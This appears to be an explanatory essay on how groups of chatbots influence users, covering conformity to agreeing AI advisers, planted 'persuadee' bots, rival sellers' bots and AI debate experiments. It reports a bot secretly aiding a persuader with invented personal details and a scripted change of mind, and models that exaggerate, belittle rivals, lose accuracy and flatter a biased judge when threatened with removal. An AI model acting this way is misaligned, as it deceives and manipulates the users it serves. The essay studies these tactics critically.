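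A simple calculation shows what a perfectly rational person would do. Suppose a question has two answers that seem equally likely, and three advisers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, one adviser being wrong doesn't make another more likely to be wrong.

The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. They therefore agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right in

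0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927

of the cases, or about 93%. Now suppose that the three advisers are copies of one model that always give the same answer. They agree every time, and they are right 70% of the time. The second and third advisers have added nothing.

Most real groups of bots are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose all three bots repeat a single answer half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same web page, and judge independently the other half. When they all agree, they are right only about 76% of the time. Even if they copied in just a fifth of cases, the figure would be about 84%. A little copying removes a lot of the benefit because copied answers are always unanimous, while independent ones usually aren't.

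By the same method, if a group of independent advisers is split and each is right 70% of the time, each vote against the majority cancels one vote for it, so the strength of the evidence depends only on the majority's lead.

| Votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One adviser alone | 70% |
| Two to one | 70% |
| Three to none | 93% |
| Three to two | 70% |
| Four to one | 93% |
| Five to none | 99% |

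If advisers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a three-to-two majority is as likely to be right as a single adviser, but the user has to read five answers instead of one. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched to a lone AI's answer 33% to 54% of the time, depending on the task, but to a three-to-two majority's answer only 21% to 30% of the time. This was not necessarily a mistake. All the AIs had learned from the same 500 past cases, so their errors probably overlapped, and a case that divided them was probably harder than average. A narrow majority may well have been right less than 70% of the time.

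A user's own opinion is also evidence. Suppose a user who is right 64% of the time, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were when answering alone, disagrees with three unanimous advisers. If everyone's errors are independent, the advisers are right in about 88% of such disagreements, and the user should nearly always give way. If the advisers are three copies of one model, they are right in only about 57%. Switching to their answer would still be slightly better on average, but a user with any special knowledge of the question should trust their own judgement.

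Following a group of bots is most reasonable when the question has a right answer, the bots are usually right about that kind of question, and they reached their answers separately. Five chatbots with different names that run on the same model and use the same documents should carry little more weight than one.

### When people treat agreement as evidence

People can use agreement among advisers quite well when they are told that the advisers are independent. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, had 60 people play an assistant doctor choosing between two diagnoses. They saw one symptom and the opinions of up to three human or AI clinicians. The instructions stated that each clinician had received separate information about the patient and was right 66.7% of the time. The symptom was equally reliable.

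With these numbers, each extra piece of evidence for a diagnosis doubles the odds that it is correct. A diagnosis favoured by a margin of three pieces of evidence, such as the symptom and two clinicians' opinions, had an 89% chance of being right. In these cases, participants chose the likelier diagnosis 90% of the time and gave it an average probability of 80%, so they treated agreement as evidence but were a little too cautious.

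The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave to each source, where 1 is the weight that probability theory recommends. They gave human clinicians 1.00, AI clinicians 0.87 and their own symptom 1.41. The difference between humans and AIs was significant but small. Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight for humans as normative influence, since both kinds of clinician were equally accurate. But nobody was watching the participants or could disapprove of them, and some participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed.

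Tsuchiya and Baba also argue that people treat agreement among AIs as evidence, and they present their results as a counterexample to Song and colleagues' conclusion. Their participants gave up their own answers far more often when the AIs were unanimous. Participants reported little pressure, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 in each of the six groups with several AIs. In two of these groups, people who considered the AIs more intelligent followed them more, and in one, people who felt more pressure followed them more. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another felt obliged to go along with the majority.

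The two experiments seem to conflict, but the different questions they asked can explain their results. Knowing how often an adviser is right helps when guessing someone's income. Being right has no clear meaning when deciding whether self-driving cars are a good idea, and three opinions in favour do not make a policy more correct. Lee and Lee's results support this explanation because, within a single experiment, a united group of bots had more effect on factual questions than on questions of value.

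The bots also differed in how independent they appeared. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the AIs often disagreed and gave different reasons, so participants had grounds to think each had made its own judgement. Song and colleagues' bots never disagreed, and participants could not infer from their agreement how often they were right.

Finally, Song and colleagues relied on questionnaires, while Tsuchiya and Baba mainly looked at whether people changed their answers. People may follow a majority because they see it as evidence, but not describe their decision that way afterwards. The two papers therefore disagree partly because they used different kinds of question and partly because they measured different things.

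The most useful next test would be to tell some participants that the bots run on one model and others that they run on several, which none of these experiments did. In Harkins and Petty's later experiment, people stopped giving extra weight to three speakers once they knew the speakers had worked together. If users react similarly to a shared model, telling them that the bots share one could stop them from giving extra weight to the bots' agreement.

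Making bots look more like people seems to matter less. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 88 additional participants the same advice from three AIs, but with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These participants did not follow the advice significantly more often, and their answers were no more accurate.

### Counting organisations instead of bots

Suppose the woman choosing an electricity supplier is in a chat with four bots. Three belong to the first supplier and handle tariffs, meters and customer advice, and one belongs to the second. The first supplier's bots all tell her that their company is cheaper. This looks like a majority of three to one, but the three bots represent the same company and probably use the same price list. It would be more accurate to count one vote for each supplier.

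She learns little even from those two votes. If a bot would recommend its own company whether or not it was cheaper, its recommendation doesn't help her tell which company is cheaper. An answer from a bot that is right 70% of the time would at least be some evidence. The figures and contract terms that each bot quotes may still be useful, since she can check them.

The second supplier's bot would nevertheless change the social situation, because the woman can expect it to support her when she doubts the first supplier's offer. Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment had no such ally when the bots disagreed with them. If Asch's finding about allies carries over, the woman will find it much easier to say no to three bots than she would have without the rival. She may also reject good advice more readily, as the participants in the income task did.

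Rival companies' bots can both be wrong even when they agree on something that loses one of them a sale. For instance, two suppliers' bots might run on the same model and misread the same government price cap. Grok and Perplexity often disagreed in their fact-checks on X, so bots from different companies are not simply copies of each other, but they may still share a mistake when they agree.

Rivals can also share an interest. Both electricity suppliers would like the woman to sign a contract today instead of asking a third company, and both charities in the pilot wanted the user to donate. The charities' bots disagreed about which charity the user should choose, but the user faced a group of two with no dissenter on whether to give at all, and neither bot had any reason to suggest keeping the money.

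## A bot that is persuaded in front of the user

A seller can also add a bot that doubts the offer at first and is then persuaded while the user watches. Researchers have tried this with animated characters and, more recently, with language models in a live chat. The live experiment did not establish that adding such a bot persuades people better than adding none, but a bot that stayed doubtful made the persuader less effective.

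### Persuading an onlooker

Suppose the woman choosing an electricity supplier is in a chat with the first supplier's bot and another bot, Robin, which introduces itself as a helper for people moving house. When the supplier's bot quotes its winter price, Robin objects that cheap tariffs usually come with an exit fee. The supplier's bot replies that the fee is only £30, and Robin answers, "That's less than I feared. I'd take it." Neither bot has asked the woman to do anything, but she has seen Robin drop its objection and endorse the tariff.

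This is vicarious persuasion, which means persuading an onlooker by addressing or persuading someone else in front of them. *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of candidates who argue with each other in a televised debate to win over viewers, and lawyers who do the same in front of a jury. Robin is a persuadee agent, a bot on the user's side of the conversation that is also a target of persuasion.

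If Robin were another persuader, it would also tell the woman to sign, and two sales pitches could put her off. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites a 2009 experiment in which people felt more alienated and gave in less often when there were more one-sided persuaders. With a persuadee agent in the chat, the user is no longer the only one being persuaded.

A bot that is being persuaded can still seem like a second persuader if it agrees too readily. In Saito (2015), *"Overheard" Persuasive Communication Using Agents*, 45 university students watched one animated character persuade another about everyday matters such as wearing a seat belt in the back of a car. When the second character agreed with everything, some students felt both characters were persuading them. Robin's doubts about the exit fee therefore help it look like a fellow customer.

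The idea goes back to research on overheard conversations. In 1962 the psychologists Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger let people listen to two graduate students talking in another room. Listeners moved further towards the students' opinions when they thought the students didn't know anyone was listening, presumably because they saw no reason for the students to slant what they said. *Persuasion through overheard communication by life-like agents* (Suzuki and Yamada, 2004) applied the technique to a shopping site, with results suggesting that a sales talk between two animated characters could make visitors more likely to buy. *Effective Engagement by Agents for Sense of Ownership and Self-Determination* (2026) reports a survey experiment on social causes with 400 people, in which messages directed at individuals worked better when people overheard them in a conversation between agents.

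Walster and Festinger's explanation doesn't fit a shared chat, because the user knows that both bots are writing in front of her. If a persuadee agent helps there, it must be for another reason, such as the example it sets or her relief at not being under pressure herself.

### Animated characters recommending films

Kantharaju and colleagues compared vicarious persuasion with direct persuasion by one or two characters. They invented nine films, three each in comedy, crime and history. For each genre, participants read the descriptions and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to watch each film. They then watched a 60-to-90-second video about the film they had rated lowest and rated that film again.

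The clip came in twelve versions, which varied the characters' gender, their status and whom they addressed. Some characters looked like film critics in their late forties, while others looked like students who enjoyed films. Every clip contained six arguments. Either one character gave all six to the viewer, two characters gave the viewer three each, or one character gave all six to another character, who listened and appeared to be persuaded.

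| Who addressed whom | Average change in rating | Self-reported persuasion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One character addressed the viewer | 0.285 | 2.882 |
| Two characters addressed the viewer | 0.413 | 3.028 |
| One character persuaded another | 0.604 | 2.969 |

Ratings of the films rose most when one character persuaded another, but viewers reported being slightly more persuaded when two characters spoke to them directly. The change in ratings did not differ significantly among the three settings, and Kantharaju and colleagues describe the result as a tendency that a larger study needs to check. If both differences are real, a researcher who relied on how persuaded viewers said they were would choose the format that raised ratings less.

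The data also have problems. The researchers excluded 156 of their first 282 recruits, partly because several had ignored the instructions and responded more than once. They then added 79 people through mailing lists. They report 209 participants, but the groups in their table add up to 205. Excluding careless or repeat respondents is sensible, but with more than half the first recruits excluded, the choice of whom to exclude could easily affect differences this small.

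Showing people the film they had rated lowest probably also raised all three averages, because people who give a film an unusually low rating tend to rate it a little higher the second time, whatever happens in between. The experiment had no group that rated the films twice without watching a clip, so it can't show how much of the 0.285 came from the character's arguments.

In one statistically significant result, the effect of the setting depended on the characters' status (p = 0.035), and critics did better when one critic persuaded another than when a critic spoke alone. This is weak support for vicarious persuasion because the researchers tested many combinations and reported only the significant results.

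### A live chat about eating habits

Viewers of the film clips could not reply, and the listening character was always persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba let people take part in the conversation and also tested a bot that stayed unconvinced. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four groups. In every group, a bot running on GPT-4.1 spent five turns encouraging the participant to eat regular meals, balanced meals or both, depending on which of their habits they had rated poorly.

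In three of the groups, a persuadee agent called Yuu joined the chat. Its messages appeared on the participant's side of the screen, with a pink robot icon that matched the participant's pink human one. The persuader's messages appeared on the other side, with a blue icon.

Yuu always began by expressing doubt. In two groups, the software changed Yuu's prompt at turn three so that it began to accept the argument. In the remaining group, Yuu kept expressing doubt to the end. In one published dialogue where the prompt changed, Yuu first questioned whether adding a single dish to a meal would make much difference, then wrote that it felt "a bit more at ease" after being told that even a convenience-store salad was fine.

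The doubtful group and one of the accepting groups had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning before the persuader joined.

The table compares attitude change in each group with attitude change in the group that had no second bot. The figures are points on a five-point scale, calculated from the published differences between groups.

| Second bot | Friendly chat beforehand | Attitude change compared with no second bot |
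|---|---|---|
| Yuu accepted at turn three | Yes | +0.267 |
| Yuu accepted at turn three | No | −0.158 |
| Yuu stayed doubtful | Yes | −0.358 |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was between the two groups that had the friendly chat. Their attitudes moved 0.625 points further when Yuu accepted the argument than when it stayed doubtful.

The friendly chat also seemed to matter. When Yuu accepted the argument, attitudes moved 0.425 points further if the chat had come first, a significant difference. Sasaki and Inaba suggest that people who felt more familiar with Yuu, or trusted it more, took its change of mind more seriously. This is plausible, but they did not measure familiarity or trust. Talking about exercise or cleaning may also have put people in the mood to improve their habits. The two groups that saw Yuu accept the argument rated the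 persuader almost equally persuasive, so those ratings would not have shown the difference in attitudes.

The measure of attitude is flawed because its wording changed. Before the chat, participants said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said what they would like to do in future. Many people would like to eat better than they do, so the new wording probably produced some apparent change in every group. Comparisons between groups are safer than comparisons over time, since everyone answered the same two versions.

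### Whether Yuu's change of mind helped

The accepting bot made the persuader more effective only in comparison with the doubtful bot, although the paper's title, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, suggests a more general effect. Neither group that saw an accepting bot changed significantly more than the group with no second bot, and the accepting group without the friendly chat changed slightly less. The firmest result is that a doubtful bot weakens persuasion.

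Participants' ratings of their own messages also seem at first to favour the accepting bot. After the conversation, participants reread it and rated how far they had accepted the argument at each of their messages. In both accepting groups, these ratings jumped between turns two and three, just when Yuu accepted the argument. They rose more gradually with the persuader alone, and did not rise significantly at that point with the doubtful bot.

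But during the first two turns, while Yuu was still objecting, people in the accepting groups were notably less receptive than people who faced the persuader alone. At least part of the jump may therefore be a recovery from doubts Yuu itself had raised. Participants also gave these ratings knowing how the conversation had ended. Before the chat, the researchers had trained them to judge whether a bot was accepting persuasion, which may have revealed what the experiment was about.

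One participant's ratings don't follow Yuu's. This person felt that two meals a day were enough, and still rated their own acceptance 1 out of 5 when Yuu was persuaded, objecting to the price of cheese and tomatoes. The rating rose to 5 one turn later, after the persuader had suggested cheaper foods and pointed out that poor health leads to medical bills. The change looks more like a response to an argument than to Yuu's example.

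Other studies support the finding about the sceptical bot. In Saito's experiment, students chose favourable responses to the persuader's points less often when the second character always objected. Chaiken (1980) mentions experiments in which people were less persuaded after overhearing an audience disapprove of a message. She suggests they may have used the audience's reaction as a shortcut, assuming that a widely shared opinion is probably right.

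It is less clear why the sceptical bot had this effect. Yuu both set an example of resistance and supplied objections. In one dialogue, it complained that adding vegetables or an egg would double the washing-up, and the participant agreed that eating out would avoid the problem. The participant may have been following Yuu's example or just thought it was right. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the persuader raise and answer the same objections. Song and colleagues found that several agreeing bots create social pressure, but Sasaki and Inaba did not ask whether participants felt any pressure from Yuu.

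The friendly chat may also account for part of the 0.358-point difference, because the group with the doubtful bot had the chat and the group with no second bot did not. People may be influenced more by a bot they have just got to know than by a stranger, so a doubtful bot might have weakened persuasion less without the chat.

### When the doubter is a competitor

None of these experiments involved rival organisations, but a competitor's bot might have a similar effect to the doubtful Yuu. If the second supplier's bot questions the exit fee and does not accept the answer, the woman sees that the first supplier has failed to convince a listener. The second supplier also knows the electricity market, so its objections may be better informed than Yuu's remarks about washing-up.

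On the other hand, the woman may discount a competitor's doubts as self-interested, whereas Yuu had no obvious reason to keep people from eating vegetables. The second supplier's bot also won't have chatted with her for five turns about her cleaning habits, and it won't seem to share her position.

When one rival bot tries to persuade another in front of the user, she will usually see the attempt fail. A candidate in a televised debate doesn't say that the opponent has a better plan, and a supplier's bot has instructions to sell its own contracts. The listener in the film experiment's clips always appeared to accept the recommendation, so that experiment's figure of 0.604 is a poor guide to rival bots.

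A bot that casts doubt on a competitor may not win the user over either. Yuu's scepticism made people less inclined to change their habits, but Yuu was not promoting another diet. In the charity pilot, if UNICEF's bot had doubted that Save the Children would spend a donation well, some users might have kept their money instead of giving it to UNICEF. The risk is smaller for an electricity supplier, because the woman has to buy from somebody.

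### The planted ally

If the first supplier also secretly ran Robin, Robin would be a planted ally, a bot that appears neutral or on the user's side but works for the seller. Market traders have long done the same with accomplices who stand in the crowd and pretend to be interested customers.

Yuu was planted in the chat to help promote healthy eating. It was instructed to help the persuader "to persuade more effectively", even while raising doubts, and not to reveal during the friendly chat that persuasion would follow. Participants could see from its name and icon that Yuu was a bot, but not that it was working with the persuader. Yuu also made up personal details, telling one participant that it let things pile up on its desk and another that it had recently got into canned mackerel.

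The most serious deception was Yuu's change of mind. When a person with real doubts is persuaded, onlookers have some reason to think the answer was good. Yuu's acceptance gave them no such reason, because the software switched Yuu's prompt at turn three regardless of what the persuader had said. Likewise, if Robin would accept an exit fee of £300 as readily as one of £30, its acceptance is no evidence that the fee is reasonable, though the woman may well take it as evidence.

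Robin's doubts could also mislead the woman. The supplier can have Robin ask about the exit fee, a question it can answer well, and never mention that the offer ends in January. She may then feel that somebody has already asked the difficult questions for her.

A bot planted to agree with the user might make the seller seem more trustworthy. In one version of Saito's experiment, the second character repeated whichever opinion the student had just chosen. Students in this version trusted the persuader more, although it behaved identically in every version. They also changed their opinions more than students who watched a constant objector, but the evidence for this is weak because the overall difference among the three versions was not significant at the 5% level. A language model could easily echo a user's doubts before appearing to be persuaded.

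The ally doesn't have to take part in the conversation. In *Leveraging the Presence of Other Robots to Promote Acceptability of Robot Persuasion*, Sakai, Ban and colleagues (2024) analysed 426 conversations with a small robot that took souvenir photos in an Osaka shopping centre. Visitors chose between two background pictures. In some conversations, the robot said that its friend had picked one of them and wanted the visitor to choose the same one. When the robot cited this friend, an imaginary robot, 66.2% of visitors chose the recommended picture. The baseline was 47.1%, the share who chose the right-hand picture when the robot recommended neither. When the robot cited ten friends, the figure was 72.0%, which was not significantly higher than with one.

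A photo background matters much less than an electricity contract. The robot also passed on a request as well as an opinion, so the friend's example may not account for the whole increase. Visitors were less willing to recommend the robot to others when it had mentioned one friend than when it had mentioned none. The tactic could do an electricity supplier more harm if the woman found out who ran Robin, since people who suspect bots of working together often keep their original opinion.

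### The case for a helpful companion

Sasaki and Inaba suggest more benign uses. A health programme could give each user a bot companion that appears to work towards the same goal and make progress first, which might keep the user motivated. They propose similar companions for online courses, public campaigns and marketing. They also think a bot that seems to overcome worries about a new technology might reassure anxious users.

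The case for using a bot that is persuaded in front of the user is stronger in health support than in selling electricity. People who join a programme to improve their diet have already chosen the goal, and they benefit if the companion helps them reach it. But a bot doesn't eat, so any progress it reports with its own diet is fiction. Kantharaju and colleagues, who also meant their film experiment to help designers of such programmes, quote a definition of behaviour-change systems that rules out coercion and deception. A companion that only pretends to have doubts and overcome them would not meet that definition.

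The benefit is also uncertain. Sasaki and Inaba measured what people wanted to eat immediately after the chat, not what they ate later, and even their most effective version did not do significantly better than the persuader alone. A health programme that copied this method would deceive its users without good evidence that they would eat better.

A programme could avoid the deception by having the companion explain at the start that it will raise common doubts and describe how real users dealt with them. Users might then see the companion less as a friend in their position, and these experiments can't show whether it would still influence them.

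## Two bots arguing opposite sides

Robin, the first supplier's planted helper, won't mention that the cheap offer ends in January, but the second supplier has an incentive to have its bot say so. If each bot exposes what the other leaves out, a user might learn more from two biased speakers than from one. Economists have worked out the conditions under which this should happen, and sales chats often don't meet them. In experiments where two AIs argued for opposite answers to a factual question, people did better than with one AI that was wrong half the time, mainly because fewer of them abandoned correct answers.

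### How rivals can expose each other

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's model, the listener can verify any information the parties provide, so they can leave things out but can't get away with lying.

Suppose the woman with the electric heating needs a tariff from October to March. The first supplier charges £90 a month until the end of December and £120 a month after that, which comes to £630. The second charges £100 a month plus a £20 joining fee, which comes to £620. If each bot quotes only its supplier's current monthly price, she picks the first supplier and pays £10 more than she would have with the second.

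The second supplier's bot can win her back by pointing out the January increase, which she can confirm in the tariff's terms. The comparison is now £630 against £600, so the first supplier's bot has a reason to bring up the joining fee. Once it does, she knows both full bills and can pick the cheaper one without knowing anything about tariffs or guessing what the bots were hiding.

If the first supplier were cheaper overall, its bot would be the one to gain if she saw the full bills. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the general result that if, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants the listener to know it, the only stable outcome is that all the information is revealed.

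Milgrom and Roberts also found that a shrewd, well-informed listener may not need to hear from a rival. If the woman knows that winter prices often rise, and that a supplier with a fixed price would boast about it, she can treat silence about January as a bad sign. Competition helps most when listeners lack this knowledge and the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. When those interests are less opposed, the listener generally needs both competition and considerable scepticism.

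### When the protection fails

The argument fails if the woman can't check the bots' claims. The first supplier's bot could reply that its price stays at £90 all winter, and she would have only one bot's word against the other's. Judging by the policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, she is unlikely to spot the false claim by instinct.

Rival bots can also share an interest in withholding information. Suppose both suppliers will raise their prices by the same amount in January. If one bot mentions the other supplier's increase, the other bot can reply in kind, and the woman may look for a third company. Both bots do better by not mentioning the increases, just as neither charity's bot had a reason to suggest that the user keep the money.

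It also matters whether a seller can reveal facts about its competitor. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, A and B, whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug suits them, or reveal nothing. Out of 100 patients, the companies can expect these sales:

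| What the companies reveal | Buy from A | Buy from B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals anything | 25 | 25 |
| Only A reveals | 20 | 40 |
| Only B reveals | 40 | 20 |
| Both reveal | 34 | 34 |

Each company sells more by staying silent about its own drug, whatever the other does. Both therefore reveal nothing, although they and their patients would be better off if both revealed everything. If each company could also reveal the truth about the other's drug, it would gain by doing so, and patients would learn about both drugs.

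The bots in the charity pilot were closer to the first version of this example, because neither answered questions about the other charity alone. A supplier creates the same problem if it tells its bot never to discuss competitors. The woman then gets two sales pitches without the cross-checking that was supposed to protect her.

If the bots only answer questions, the January increase may never come up unless she asks how long the price lasts. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people were too optimistic about what sellers hadn't disclosed. It also cites a 2019 experiment by Sheth in which competition made sellers disclose more but hardly changed what buyers inferred from missing information.

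Finally, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can obscure a rival's information with useless messages. A chatbot that writes 300 words a reply could do that. A strict word limit would prevent it but might discourage bots from sharing facts about their rivals, because each fact would take up space they could use for their own pitch. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when speakers give something up by disclosing information, they may reveal less if they expect others to reveal more, so an additional speaker can leave the listener worse off.

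### Competition with people as the sellers

In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove that when one speaker's gain is the other's loss, competition leads to full disclosure under most kinds of preference. Wu and Ye tested a simple case in a laboratory and found that competition helped, but by much less than the theory predicts.

A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and a participant had to guess its colour. Another participant, the sender, earned money only if the guess was red. The sender couldn't lie, but could choose whether an accurate detector, a slanted one or neither would report on the ball. The accurate detector was always right, while the slanted one reported every red ball and a fifth of the blue balls as red.

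A lone sender should pick the slanted detector. It reports red 44% of the time instead of 30%, and a red report is still right 68% of the time, so the guesser should follow it. Most senders realised this. In another version, a second sender, paid if the guess was blue, saw the first report and then chose a detector that could be slanted towards blue. The first sender should now pick the accurate detector, because the rival can undermine a slanted report.

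Guessers got significantly more information from two senders than from one, and earned more. But first senders still chose the slanted detector most often, and the total information fell well short of full disclosure. Most of the improvement came from the second sender's report rather than from greater honesty by the first. Second senders and guessers didn't always punish a slanted report, so first senders earned as much from slanting as from accuracy.

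If rival bots behave similarly, the second supplier's bot will help the woman mainly by adding facts. Its presence may not make the first supplier's bot more honest.

### Debates between two AIs

AI safety researchers have tested the same idea with chatbots. They hope people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two of the systems argue for opposite answers. The researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time.

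In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about Covid-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Everyone marked each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after a chat.

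In the debates, two GPT-4o bots argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false", and the judge could question either. In the other chats, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for its assigned answer. Each format had 448 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Two debaters | One adviser |
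|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate had its largest advantage over a single adviser among judges with mainstream views, whose final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate. Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points, but the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant.

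Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate. After talking to one adviser they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

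Based on the published figures, judges with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth, but only 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood, compared with 70% in the debate. If people responded to an adviser in the same way however reliable it was, judges would do better with a single adviser than with a debate once the adviser argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. Two rival bots may therefore serve the woman better than one supplier's bot, but worse than an independent adviser that is usually right.

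### Keeping a right answer

In October 2026 a second team, Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested debate on less familiar subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific developments, including nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Participants chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

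Among the 92 readers in the main debate group, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and average confidence rose from 58 to 68. Among 80 people who talked to a single adviser instead, the share who were right fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73.

The 16-point gain is probably a high estimate. Two other groups also read debates and gave new answers before discussing them. They improved by 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people, the share who were right rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

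The published figures from both experiments also show who changed their minds. The next table combines the three debate groups in the 2026 experiment.

| Experiment and format | Corrected a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, two debaters | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, two debaters | 35% | 16% |
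| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 41% | 44% |

People who began with the right answer were much more likely to keep it after a debate than after talking to one adviser, but people who began with a wrong answer were no more likely to correct it. This makes sense because nobody opposes a single adviser who argues for the falsehood, whereas in a debate one bot always defends the truth. The result also fits the experiments on advice panels, where one dissenting AI made it easier for people to keep their own correct answer.

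Debate was less able to correct a mistaken view of the whole subject. In all three groups, people who began with such a view, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, were still right less than half the time after a debate.

The comparison with a single adviser is imperfect because people read the 2026 debates as finished transcripts but chatted live with the adviser. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

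### When AIs judge or take sides

The woman might prefer to let her own AI assistant read the suppliers' arguments and choose for her. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this would not be reliably better than reading them herself. When AI models judged the debates without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The stronger models often already knew the answer, so they had little to gain from the debates. An assistant would not already know next winter's tariffs, so it might benefit more.

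The debaters may not be equally matched either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They treated a model's most frequent answer to a question as its belief, and kept only questions where rewording didn't change the answer. Models won more often when arguing for the side they already favoured, but the judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be persuaded in the same way. When a different AI compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against a model's usual view as better written.

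If the result extends to people, a model's leanings would be another reason why rivals using the same model and instructions can end up with unequal advocates. Speaking order could add to the imbalance, as it may have in the charity pilot. When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured whichever spoke second, because that debater could answer the other's latest argument and had the last word.

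### From a debate to a shop or a campaign

Both sides in the debates had the same number of turns and used the same model. In a shop, the larger company may have the better bot, and the smaller one may not get an equal chance to reply.

Rahman and colleagues also gave their debaters relevant sources to cite. A supplier's bot works from material its own company chose and may have very little information about the rival's contracts. The second supplier's bot can expose the January increase only if it has access to the first supplier's terms.

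Each question in these experiments also had a right answer, which one debater always defended. When two companies both sell poor contracts, neither bot argues for the woman's best option, which is to sign with somebody else. She can at least calculate which tariff costs less over the winter, but a voter can't choose between two parties that way, because much of the choice depends on what the voter values. The finding that debate helps people keep right answers doesn't apply directly to a choice like that.

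Participants also knew they were being paid to judge. Carro and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. A customer who just wants to get the heating on may read only the first line of each reply before buying electricity.

### What rivalry does to the messages

The researchers told the debaters to argue for a position, but did not threaten them with anything if they lost. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested such a threat in *The Hunger Game Debate*. They put four leading AI models from different companies in a group discussion and compared an ordinary version with one in which the models were told that only one could win and that losers would be "removed from the platform".

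The largest effects appeared in tasks with no single right answer. When the models had to write short persuasive essays on social issues, a score for competitive behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18. The models mostly exaggerated the quality of their own work, but they also used more alarmist language and belittled one another. Factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26, on a scale where 1 means every claim was correct. On difficult search questions with a definite answer, accuracy fell much less, from 24% to 20%.

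This complicates the argument that rivals protect the listener. A bot can compete by pointing out a rival's January price increase, which gives her useful information, or by mocking the rival, which doesn't. A bot may not lose customers by being less accurate either, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

Adding an AI that commented fairly on each round reduced the competitive behaviour from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised accuracy to 0.36, which was still lower than in the ordinary discussion. When the commentator favoured particular models regardless of what they wrote, the models began to flatter it. In a sales chat the customer decides who wins, so her reactions might similarly encourage careful answers or flattery.

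However, no people read these discussions. Other AI models scored the behaviour and checked the facts, so we don't know whether people would have found the boasting persuasive or irritating. The models in the discussions were also competing to give the best answer to one question, not speaking for rival organisations. Few companies would threaten their chatbot with removal, and the charities' bots, which faced no such threat, were polite in their published exchange.

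### Trust in a bot that disagrees

A bot that disagrees with a user may lose their trust, even if it argues fairly. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), Song, Yang and colleagues had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each person talked to one GPT-3.5 bot, which opposed their views, agreed with them or gave an argument for each side.

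| The bot's behaviour | Average trust (1 to 7) | Changed their stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the user | 4.56 | 59% |
| Gave both sides | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreed with the user | 5.17 | 33% |

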